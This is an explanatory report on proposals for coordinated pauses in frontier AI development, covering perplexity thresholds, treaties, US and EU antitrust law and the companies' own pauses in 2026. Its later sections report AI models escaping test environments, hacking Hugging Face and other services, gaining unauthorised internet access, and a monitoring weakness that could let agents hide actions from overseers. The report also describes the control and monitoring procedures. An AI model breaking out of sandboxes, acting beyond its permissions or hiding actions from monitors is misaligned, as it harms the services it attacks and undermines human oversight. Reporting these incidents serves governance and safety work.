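The best argument for using perplexity is that a general measure might at least indicate that new abilities are likely, whereas a test for a known danger can't detect an ability that nobody has thought of. Perplexity also tends to fall fairly predictably as developers use more computing power, so they could often tell in advance when they would reach a limit.

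Pachocki himself listed several weaknesses of a perplexity limit, according to Mint's *Explained*. Developers measure perplexity on different data, and the score does not correspond to any particular task. It also does not reflect improvements made after the initial training, including the step-by-step reasoning that has made models much more capable. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still make its model far more dangerous.

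Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, because some text is inherently unpredictable. Moving from 0.70 to 0.65 removes half of the remaining error if the lowest possible score is 0.6, but only an eighth if it is 0.3. Equal drops in the score may therefore represent very different gains in capability.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief said perplexity scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable, and that researchers at Google DeepMind said a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. The second objection matters less for a halt, because an inaccurate model can still be dangerous.

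Altman and Brockman wanted the first threshold to depend on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. Pachocki's example of a milestone was a successor to current monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. But he did not define the milestone in his proposal or say who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). A developer that joined now would be agreeing to stop without knowing what it would have to do to resume.

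### Slowing one country first

AI Futures Project argued that the United States could start slowing its own companies without waiting for China. The simplest option it proposed is a temporary ban on improving frontier models. Companies could use their computing power only to run existing models for customers, but they would keep earning revenue, which should make the ban easier for them to accept.

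A longer-lasting option reserves perhaps 70% of each company's computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions, so a company that secretly used that share to improve its models would bear the whole expense while its rivals shared the benefits. Auditors would check how companies used their computing power. Companies would also have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated text, since a friendly customer could otherwise do their research for them.

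The group's preferred long-term option is for the government to limit each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, as estimated by outside assessors. Its example limit was 1% a month, which it called enormously high. If three companies each ran that risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would reach 40% in about 17 months and about two-thirds in three years. A monthly limit alone does not guarantee that slowing down is safer, because slower development allows more months in which something could go wrong. The limit would have to fall over time or apply to total risk.

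The group estimated that the United States led China by four to eight months. It thought China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn from US models and algorithms and would slow down too. If China came close to taking the lead, the United States could speed up again. The group added that US companies can't yet protect their models from foreign spies, so racing ahead might just give China better models to steal.

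Hot Air disputes the size of the lead and cites an index on which a Chinese open-weight model is 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. One index is weak evidence, especially since companies may have better unreleased models. But if the lead is only a few months, the United States could slow down alone for only a short time before losing it.

### Agreements between states

The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, has proposed a deal with China based on trade. Such a deal would let each side withdraw trade benefits if the other cheats, without anyone having to vote on a penalty. It may also be easier to negotiate than a treaty about superintelligence, because a government can want the trade benefits whether or not it believes superintelligence is dangerous.

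In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a much stricter draft treaty. MIRI is a non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if developers build it with current methods. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a thousandth of what Hot Air says current frontier models use. Members would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. The ban would last until development could proceed without the risk of catastrophe.

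Inspectors would track AI chips, and any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Each H100 can perform up to about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. At 40% of that speed, 16 chips would reach the treaty's limit in about five years, and 1,000 would reach it in a month. Members could pressure states that refused to comply, and use force as a last resort. MIRI's researchers acknowledged that the political will for such a treaty did not yet exist.

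Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, has suggested a model in which countries build advanced AI together. It is based on Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. Countries in a joint project have less reason to race, provided that they don't run rival projects of their own.

Intelsat weighted votes by investment, and the US share was initially about 61%. Its permanent rules, which took effect in 1973, capped each member at 40% of the votes. A major decision needed either two-thirds of the weighted votes from at least four board members, or the support of all but three board members regardless of their weight. The second route prevented a large investor from blocking everyone else.

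Among the five developers, a two-thirds rule weighted by computing power gives A a veto. If a proposal could also pass with the votes of all but one developer, B, C, D and E could outvote A. A would accept this only if membership was valuable enough. That was easier to arrange for Intelsat, because most of its members had no other way to get a global satellite network, whereas a leading AI developer can continue alone.

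### The designs compared

| Design | Trigger | Who decides | Verification | Resumption test | If one party refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaga and Schuett, shared auditor | One model fails a test | The auditor | Auditor's access to models | A safety threshold, not yet defined | Non-members continue; members that breach pay damages |
| Amodei's proposed law | A model passes a capability threshold without the required safeguards | A US agency | Mandatory tests and embedded evaluators | Safeguards that satisfy the agency | US companies must comply; foreign ones need not |
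| OpenAI's limits | Perplexity and other tests reach a limit | Undecided | Undecided | Adequate monitoring, not yet defined | Undecided |
| AI Futures Project's computing shares | A government order | The US government | Auditors inside companies | Government adjusts the shares as capabilities change | US companies must comply; the US can speed up if China races |
| MIRI's treaty | Training or research above fixed limits | Member states | Chip tracking and inspections | Development without risk of catastrophe | Pressure, with force as a last resort |
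| Intelsat model | A vote | Members, with weighted votes | Access to the joint project | Another vote | Outvoted members comply or leave |

Under most of these designs, developers don't make the decision to halt, so a single developer can't veto it. Developers would then argue about who appoints the auditor or agency and where it sets the threshold. The designs are most detailed about verification and least detailed about resumption, and uncertainty about when they could resume may put developers off joining.

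### When one developer disputes the test

Suppose C's new model fails a safety test of whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. D, which has a similar model, argues that the test was flawed.

Under Alaga and Schuett's design with a shared auditor, the auditor tells developer C to stop and notifies A, B and D, which have promised to pause similar models when they receive such a notice. E has not signed and keeps training. D has to pause even if it disputes the auditor's test, and it has to appeal to the same auditor, which also decides whether D's model is similar and when work can resume. Alaga and Schuett included an independent arbitrator only in the version where developers sign a contract with each other. Adding one to the shared-auditor design would be sensible, as long as the pause continued during the appeal.

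Under Amodei's proposed law, the agency decides whether to block developer C's model. If that model fails, developer D does not automatically have to stop, because the agency must judge D's model separately. Nobody then needs to define how similar the two models are, and the government can force D to comply if the agency rules against it. But D can keep training until the agency decides. If that takes two months, D gains two months on C, and developers learn to avoid being tested first. The law could prevent this by allowing a short pause for models that might share the problem.

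In both cases D would probably ask for another test. Suppose each test catches 60% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 5% of safe ones, and that 10% of models like C's are dangerous. After one failure, the chance that C's model is dangerous is 57%. If the model then passes an independent test, the chance falls to 36%, and a second pass lowers it to 19%. It takes a third pass to bring the chance below the original 10%. This supports Alaga and Schuett's suggestion that the threshold for resuming should be more demanding than the one for stopping. If the tests tend to miss the same dangerous models, even three passes may be only weak evidence that the model is safe.

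### Would the leading companies write the rules?

Karpf questioned whether the AI industry should regulate itself at all. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to protect its dominance. Hot Air has since made that accusation and added that many potential evaluators have financial or personal ties to Anthropic. Hot Air does not show that these ties have changed any evaluation, but they are a good reason for the government to choose and pay the evaluators.

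The details of a rule can also favour large companies. Amodei wrote in November that the regulation Anthropic has supported applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies. Hot Air disputes this, because draft legislation that Anthropic circulated reportedly set the threshold for frontier models at 10²⁵ training calculations, about 1% of what the largest models now use. California and New York set it at 10²⁶. A low threshold would cover smaller companies, for which testing is a heavier burden.

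Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI agreed with many of Amodei's principles but doubted that Anthropic would support them in practice. According to Common Dreams, he said the only bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted would override some state laws and let the government block models only if they posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In his essay, Amodei supports much broader government powers. He also says that states should be free to adopt stricter rules and that companies should remain liable for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with Amodei on both points. Bullock suggested writing the bill that the essay describes to see whether Anthropic backs it.

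The form of a limit also affects whether it protects the leader. Under a fixed capability threshold, A has to stop when it reaches the threshold, and B and C can catch up. A keeps its lead under a speed limit that lets every developer improve at the same maximum rate. The objection is therefore stronger against a speed limit than against a fixed threshold, although A could still try to set the threshold just above its own latest model.

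### Would a pause help the least careful?

A pause could also put careful developers at a disadvantage, because they would stop while careless ones continued. Altman and Brockman gave this as a reason for shared standards, and Amodei argued that one company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A law solves this problem among companies in one country. Amodei also wants to limit the advantage of companies in China by blocking their access to advanced chips and to data centres abroad.

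Alaga and Schuett argued in 2023 that a pause would also let developers that have neglected safety catch up on it, but this helps only if those developers pause. They doubted that a pause would let China catch up, partly because they expected Chinese companies to avoid building frontier models for fear that their government would punish them. Chinese companies now release new flagship models regularly, which undermines that reason.

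A badly designed pause could also make progress faster afterwards. If developers keep improving their algorithms while they are barred from training large models, they could combine all those improvements in the first training run after the pause. Alaga and Schuett therefore wanted a pause to slow research as well as releases. AI Futures Project pointed to a similar danger from chips that accumulate during a long international halt. If the agreement collapsed, countries could use all those chips at once, so the group's earlier plan included a threat to destroy them.

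## Whether competition law lets developers agree to pause

Developers who agree among themselves to pause are promising their competitors to hold back products. US competition (antitrust) law generally prohibits such promises, so a company's lawyers may reject a joint pause before anyone has negotiated its terms.

### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They also require an agreement between separate parties, so a developer that decides on its own to stop a training run doesn't violate section 1.

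Courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal per se and don't consider the reasons for them. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that a court could put a joint pause in this category because the developers would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

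Suppose four rival developers agree to halt training for six months. If a court considers this a limit on output, customers who sue have to prove that the agreement existed and cost them money, and the developers can't defend it as reasonable. If the court instead applies the rule of reason, the customers also have to show that the halt harmed competition, and the developers can respond by pointing to its benefits.

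An agreement that limits output is not always illegal per se. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a limit on televised college football games because sports teams have to agree on some rules to compete at all, but it still struck the limit down. Developers could argue that a shared safety test also needs common rules. They would find it harder to argue that they can't sell AI models without agreeing on when to train them.

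The law firm Holland & Knight advises that the form of a commitment matters. A court would view a promise to slow down together very differently from a promise to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable.

### Safety as a defence

The most discouraging precedent for developers is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good, so judges could not ask whether it was bad for a particular industry, and that an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act.

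Even under the rule of reason, developers would need to show a benefit to competition. They could probably argue that common tests help customers compare models. But the main reason for a pause is that competition makes AI dangerous, and that argument would be hard to make there.

Good motives do not excuse an agreement that is illegal per se. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, DC, who had together refused to take new cases for poor defendants until the city raised their pay. Higher pay might have led to better legal defence, but the Court still treated the refusal as illegal per se.

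Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers than with the engineers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly affect people who never bought anything from the developers. But a collapsing bridge can also kill people who didn't hire the engineer, so this is mainly a difference of scale. A better distinction may be that the engineers banned price competition on every project, however simple, while a pause after a failed test would apply only to certain models.

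### Why a more effective pause is riskier

Felstead finds that the legal risk varies among the four versions of Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pause. The risk is low if each developer decides separately whether to pause, but much higher if the developers sign an agreement with each other, which a court could treat as illegal per se. A shared auditor is easier to defend because each developer signs a contract only with the auditor, although one developer's failed test would still stop its competitors' work.

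Two recent cases about pricing software suggest how courts might view a shared auditor. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a claim that Atlantic City casino hotels had fixed room rates through software that used their private data, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Another appeals court had rejected a similar claim against Las Vegas hotels in 2025. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) attributes the different outcomes to whether the software pooled competitors' private information. An auditor that uses one developer's private test results to tell its rivals to stop would be closer to the Atlantic City case.

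As Felstead points out, the terms that make a pause work are also evidence that an agreement exists:

| Term | Why developers want it | What it would help to prove in court |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a failed test | The others know when to stop | Competitors told each other when to hold back |
| Verification | Nobody has to take a rival's word | Each developer relied on the others to stop |
| Penalties | Cheating becomes unprofitable | The promises were binding |
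| Minimum-participation clause | Nobody has to pause alone | Each developer stopped because the others did |
| Resumption test | Everyone can restart together | Competitors jointly decided when products could return |

Developers could avoid creating this evidence by keeping their promises vague and unverified, but they would then have little reason to trust each other.

A developer's public promise to pause if its rivals do could be treated as an invitation to collude. In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law along with the Justice Department, can act against an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 it did so against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to offer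 a rival a truce on prices. Although an offer to pause for safety has a very different purpose, it takes a similar form.

A company that loses a private antitrust case pays three times the plaintiffs' losses. If 50 million people pay $20 a month for AI services, and a six-month slowdown makes those services worth 10% less to them, they lose $600 million. The damages would then be $1.8 billion, and a court can make any one of the companies that agreed to the slowdown pay the whole amount. State governments can sue too, even if federal officials approve of the pause.

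### The lawsuit over the September slowdown

Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay on pacing. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind had publicly supported it the day it appeared. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that this was an illegal agreement that makes their subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying users across the United States.

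The plaintiffs don't object to each company slowing down separately, or to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their complaint says competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*), which is essentially the rule from the engineers' case.

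The plaintiffs still have to show that there was an agreement, and public support for an essay is much weaker evidence of one than a signed timetable. They also have to show harm. In another 2026 case, consumers claimed that Google's deals to be the default search engine had held back innovation. A judge dismissed the claims because the consumers had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. AI subscribers may need evidence that better models would have reached them sooner without the agreement.

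SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to separate the claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision was procedural and did not settle whether the companies had an illegal agreement.

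### The request for a waiver

Amodei had foreseen the legal problem in his September essay. The second of his three steps requires competitors to coordinate, unlike the first, embedded evaluators. He asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on AI risks for several weeks, and compared this to safety cooperation among airlines, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

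Amodei and Altman could both be right, because companies probably don't need a waiver to discuss how to test models but may need one to agree on how fast to build them. By October, AI companies had expanded their request, asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

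FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the companies from competitors. His predecessor Lina Khan said existing laws could deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said no exemption is needed because the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. An article on the legal site Mondaq collects these remarks. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller AI developer Cohere, was also sceptical. A company of that size might have to follow rules its larger rivals wrote together. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse.

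Past abuses give some reason to be suspicious of safety standards that competitors set together. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its electrical code. The Supreme Court ruled against the manufacturers in 1988. The leading AI developers could similarly set a safety standard that their own models pass and a newcomer's fail.

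Kanter's assurance is convincing for companies that want to warn each other about a security flaw, but it doesn't help companies that want to slow down together. An agreement to slow down raises harder questions, according to the Mondaq article.

It is unclear how much fear of antitrust law prevents cooperation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites testimony by Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. He said its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, in which a rival trains its model on the outputs of theirs, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it. But the companies would benefit from an exemption, so this testimony is not neutral. On 17 September Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any frontier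 developer with a concern. He said none had asked for one, which suggests that the companies may not consider the law their main obstacle.

### Where official guidance stands

The Justice Department and the FTC published general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them as outdated in December 2024, over Ferguson's objection, according to Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026). The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 and took comments until May, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. They were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In September, Woodward said the administration was also considering whether to extend its cybersecurity guidance to AI.

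The guidance still appeared unfinished in early December. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, most of a panel of antitrust experts opposed an exemption, and many of them wanted guidance. The Justice Department issued a memo on AI on 3 December, but it covers how prosecutors will judge a company's own controls. Smalley (2026), describing the memo in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, does not mention cooperation between competitors.

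One of the Chamber's experts argued that the engineers' case may prevent agencies from weighing safety against harm to competition at all. If so, new guidance could explain which safety work is already lawful, but it could not make a joint slowdown lawful.

### The routes available

Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing routes leave companies more room than the debate about a waiver suggests. For most safety work that is probably true, but a joint pause has fewer options:

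| Route | Could it allow a joint pause? | Would it protect developers from private lawsuits? |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Only if the Justice Department accepts the plan | No |
| Agency statement like the one on cybersecurity | Doubtful | No, though courts may give it some weight |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | No, because it excludes limits on output | It limits damages for the cooperation it covers |
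| Bill introduced in July 2026 | Yes, after notice to the Justice Department | Yes, if they prove good faith |
| Law that requires the pause | Yes | Largely |

Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and receive a business review letter stating whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC can issue similar advisory opinions. Just Security objects that these reviews often take months, which is too slow for an urgent warning. The delay would matter less for a pause agreement, because developers could submit it well before any model fails a test. But a later administration could take a different view. The antitrust division had three heads in 2026, and President Trump nominated a fourth in July.

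The model for new guidance is a statement on cybersecurity that the two agencies issued in April 2014. It said companies were unlikely to violate antitrust law by sharing technical details of cyber threats, such as the signatures of malicious software. It did not cover prices, output or business plans. Companies were still unsure about private lawsuits, so 20 months later Congress passed a law that explicitly protected this kind of sharing.

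The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason and can reduce triple damages to actual losses. Felstead suggests amending the Act to allow temporary limits on output that demonstrably reduce a specific risk and are subject to review.

One senator and one representative from each party introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July 2026. It would protect coordinated delays in developing or releasing AI if they address listed risks, such as help with biological weapons or a serious loss of human control. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department first and prove that they acted in good faith and only to reduce those risks. That last condition could be difficult for A to meet, because it would benefit commercially from any delay that preserved its lead. The Just Security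 article, written by people who helped to shape the bill, supports it.

Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Amodei's November proposal would have the same advantage in cases where an agency ordered the pause. Courts also generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would restrict competition. A, B, C and D could therefore draft a pause bill together and lobby for it, although signing the same text as a private contract might be illegal. The difficulty would be getting Congress to pass the bill.

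### European Union law

EU competition law would also apply to a pause that affected European customers. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit technical development. Companies can breach it without a formal agreement. Mayer Brown reports that an EU official, discussing pricing software, said coordinated behaviour or an exchange of information can be enough. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required.

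But EU law explicitly allows restrictive agreements that promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefits, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave a substantial part of it intact. In 1999 the Commission approved a deal in which manufacturers stopped making and importing the least energy-efficient washing machines, partly because it would reduce pollution. Developers could use this precedent to defend a joint refusal to release models that fail a safety test. A general slowdown would be harder to defend because it would also delay safe models. Companies now have to judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions, and the Commission or a court may later disagree.

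## What AI companies pledged and did on their own

A company can pause on its own without breaking competition law, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026. They had also published policies on what they would do if a rival got ahead, cut corners or slowed down. The main source on how far they followed these policies is the companies themselves, which have an interest in looking responsible.

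### Promises that depend on rivals

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

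If every developer kept such a promise, nobody would race at the end. But OpenAI alone would judge whether the rival was careful enough, and few companies believe that a competitor is more careful than they are. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new principles of April 2026 do not mention stepping aside. In them, OpenAI says it expects to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so it is unclear whether the promise stands. The promise may no longer matter, because no rival can reach AGI first if OpenAI already has. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September that he believed it had, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

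The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. If another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

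The argument for this clause is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if people can get the same dangerous help from another. But suppose the safeguards of developers A, B and C score 10, 8 and 4, and that A and B both have this clause. If C releases a dangerous model, A and B could both drop to just above 4, so the least careful developer determines how far the others can relax. The clause also does not require OpenAI to tighten its safeguards when a rival does.

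Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed it to delay models that could cause a catastrophe until it had adequate safeguards, regardless of what its rivals did. It revised the policy in February 2026. Anthropic now promises to delay dangerous AI only while it believes that it has "a significant lead", according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, which quotes Axios.

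The new condition makes commercial sense because a company with a large lead can pause for a while without being overtaken, but it also limits how long a pause can last. Amodei wrote in November that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). So under the revised policy, Anthropic could stop for a few months at most. If it did not consider that a significant lead, it would not have to stop at all.

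In June 2026, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. This statement covers the case where it has no such lead. Anthropic also wanted its main competitors to have "systems in place" for a pause before one became necessary, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro push a global AI pause*. But Anthropic stated only an expectation, which is weaker than a promise, and nobody can yet reliably verify that a rival has stopped training. Two companies with this policy could also each wait for the other to pause first.

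The February policy and the June statement would work better together if several developers adopted both. Suppose developer A is four months ahead and finds that its new model is dangerous. The February policy makes A pause because it has a lead. B, C and D can verify the pause, so under the June statement they pause too. A's lead over them stops shrinking, and A can continue its pause until E, which has adopted neither policy, gets close. If A is only two weeks ahead, the February policy doesn't make it pause, so the June statement doesn't make B, C and D pause either.

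Companies can also rewrite these policies without outside approval. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, but it had not published the detailed warning-sign tests that its original promise required, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that it had changed the system in October 2024, and that its current policy included capability thresholds for the fourth level. If Anthropic had made the same promise in a contract, it would have needed the other parties' consent to change it.

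Supporters of voluntary policies argue that they can be useful because legislatures can more easily require what companies already do. A policy that companies abandon when it becomes inconvenient is a less useful model for a law, though legislators may learn from it which requirements need enforcement.

### The pauses of July to November 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI shut down a service it used for training on 20 July. OpenAI also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and decided case by case which work could resume.

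OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a further two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it when it succeeds at tasks. OpenAI also postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

OpenAI had a second reason for caution. It said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's framework and requires safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI therefore paused all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Of the 2026 pauses, this one followed most clearly from a written policy.

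However, OpenAI did not follow its framework in every respect. In the 2025 version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August the update was still a plan, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was at the Critical level, and the company released the model two days later.

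After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic found that its own models had breached real systems during tests. It paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company also stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

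In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training again and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

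| Company and date | What stopped | What continued | Cause | Length | Who decided | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from 20 July | Frontier models running code or using internet tools in research clusters | Work that met new controls | Hugging Face attack | Varied by project | OpenAI | Mainly OpenAI |
| OpenAI, July–August | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release; its largest planned run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Hugging Face attack and early results from Astra | Two weeks; the largest run was still on hold on 18 August | OpenAI | Mainly OpenAI |
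| OpenAI, from 7 August | Astra work below the new security standard | Astra work that met it | Possible Critical cyber capability | Until each project met the standard | OpenAI, under its framework | Mainly OpenAI |
| Anthropic, summer | Riskier training environments, external cyber evaluations, new product features | Other training | Breaches during tests | Several weeks | Anthropic | Mainly Anthropic |
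| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | Security tests with AI agents | A model's unauthorised internet access | 11 days | OpenAI | Mainly OpenAI |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research | No incident; better safeguards wanted | At least six weeks | Anthropic | Anthropic, perhaps its embedded evaluators |

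Outsiders had little chance to check any of this. In October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review of OpenAI earlier in the year had found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Checking that a training run has stopped also requires access that outsiders mostly lacked.

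OpenAI has a detailed procedure for pausing individual activities. Its monitoring system is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious behaviour. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The default is therefore to stop, which avoids the delay of having to persuade everyone that a danger is real. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic has built a similar tool, which blocks suspicious actions and alerts a human.

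Each of these procedures applies within one company, so Anthropic does not have to stop anything after an alarm at OpenAI. The closest thing to a joint response came in the summer, when Anthropic found its own breaches after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Unlike a developer in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, Anthropic had no duty to respond and chose for itself what to do.

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

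Unlike the other pauses, Anthropic's November delay was not caused by an incident. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said it first wanted better protection against theft of its models and better alignment, and that he would extend the delay if necessary. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, more than 100 additional employees are moving to safety projects, and Anthropic has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

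If a rival is three months behind, a six-week pause could use up half of Anthropic's lead. But the pause would probably set Anthropic back by less than six weeks. Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research would continue and make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). The company can also use the computing power set aside for pretraining to serve customers or run experiments.

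As a trial, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. A company acting alone has good reason to accept a shorter wait, because its competitors can use their newest models immediately.

As far as Anthropic's account shows, the delay also went further than the February policy required. Anthropic reported no danger that would have obliged it to stop, and it said it led US rivals by a few months at most. So the weaker written promise did not lead to less caution in this case, though it would have allowed Anthropic to start in November.

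### The endorsements of 12 September

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published his first essay on pacing. Berkowitz records how other AI leaders responded over the next nine hours. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was correct but the details "need working through".

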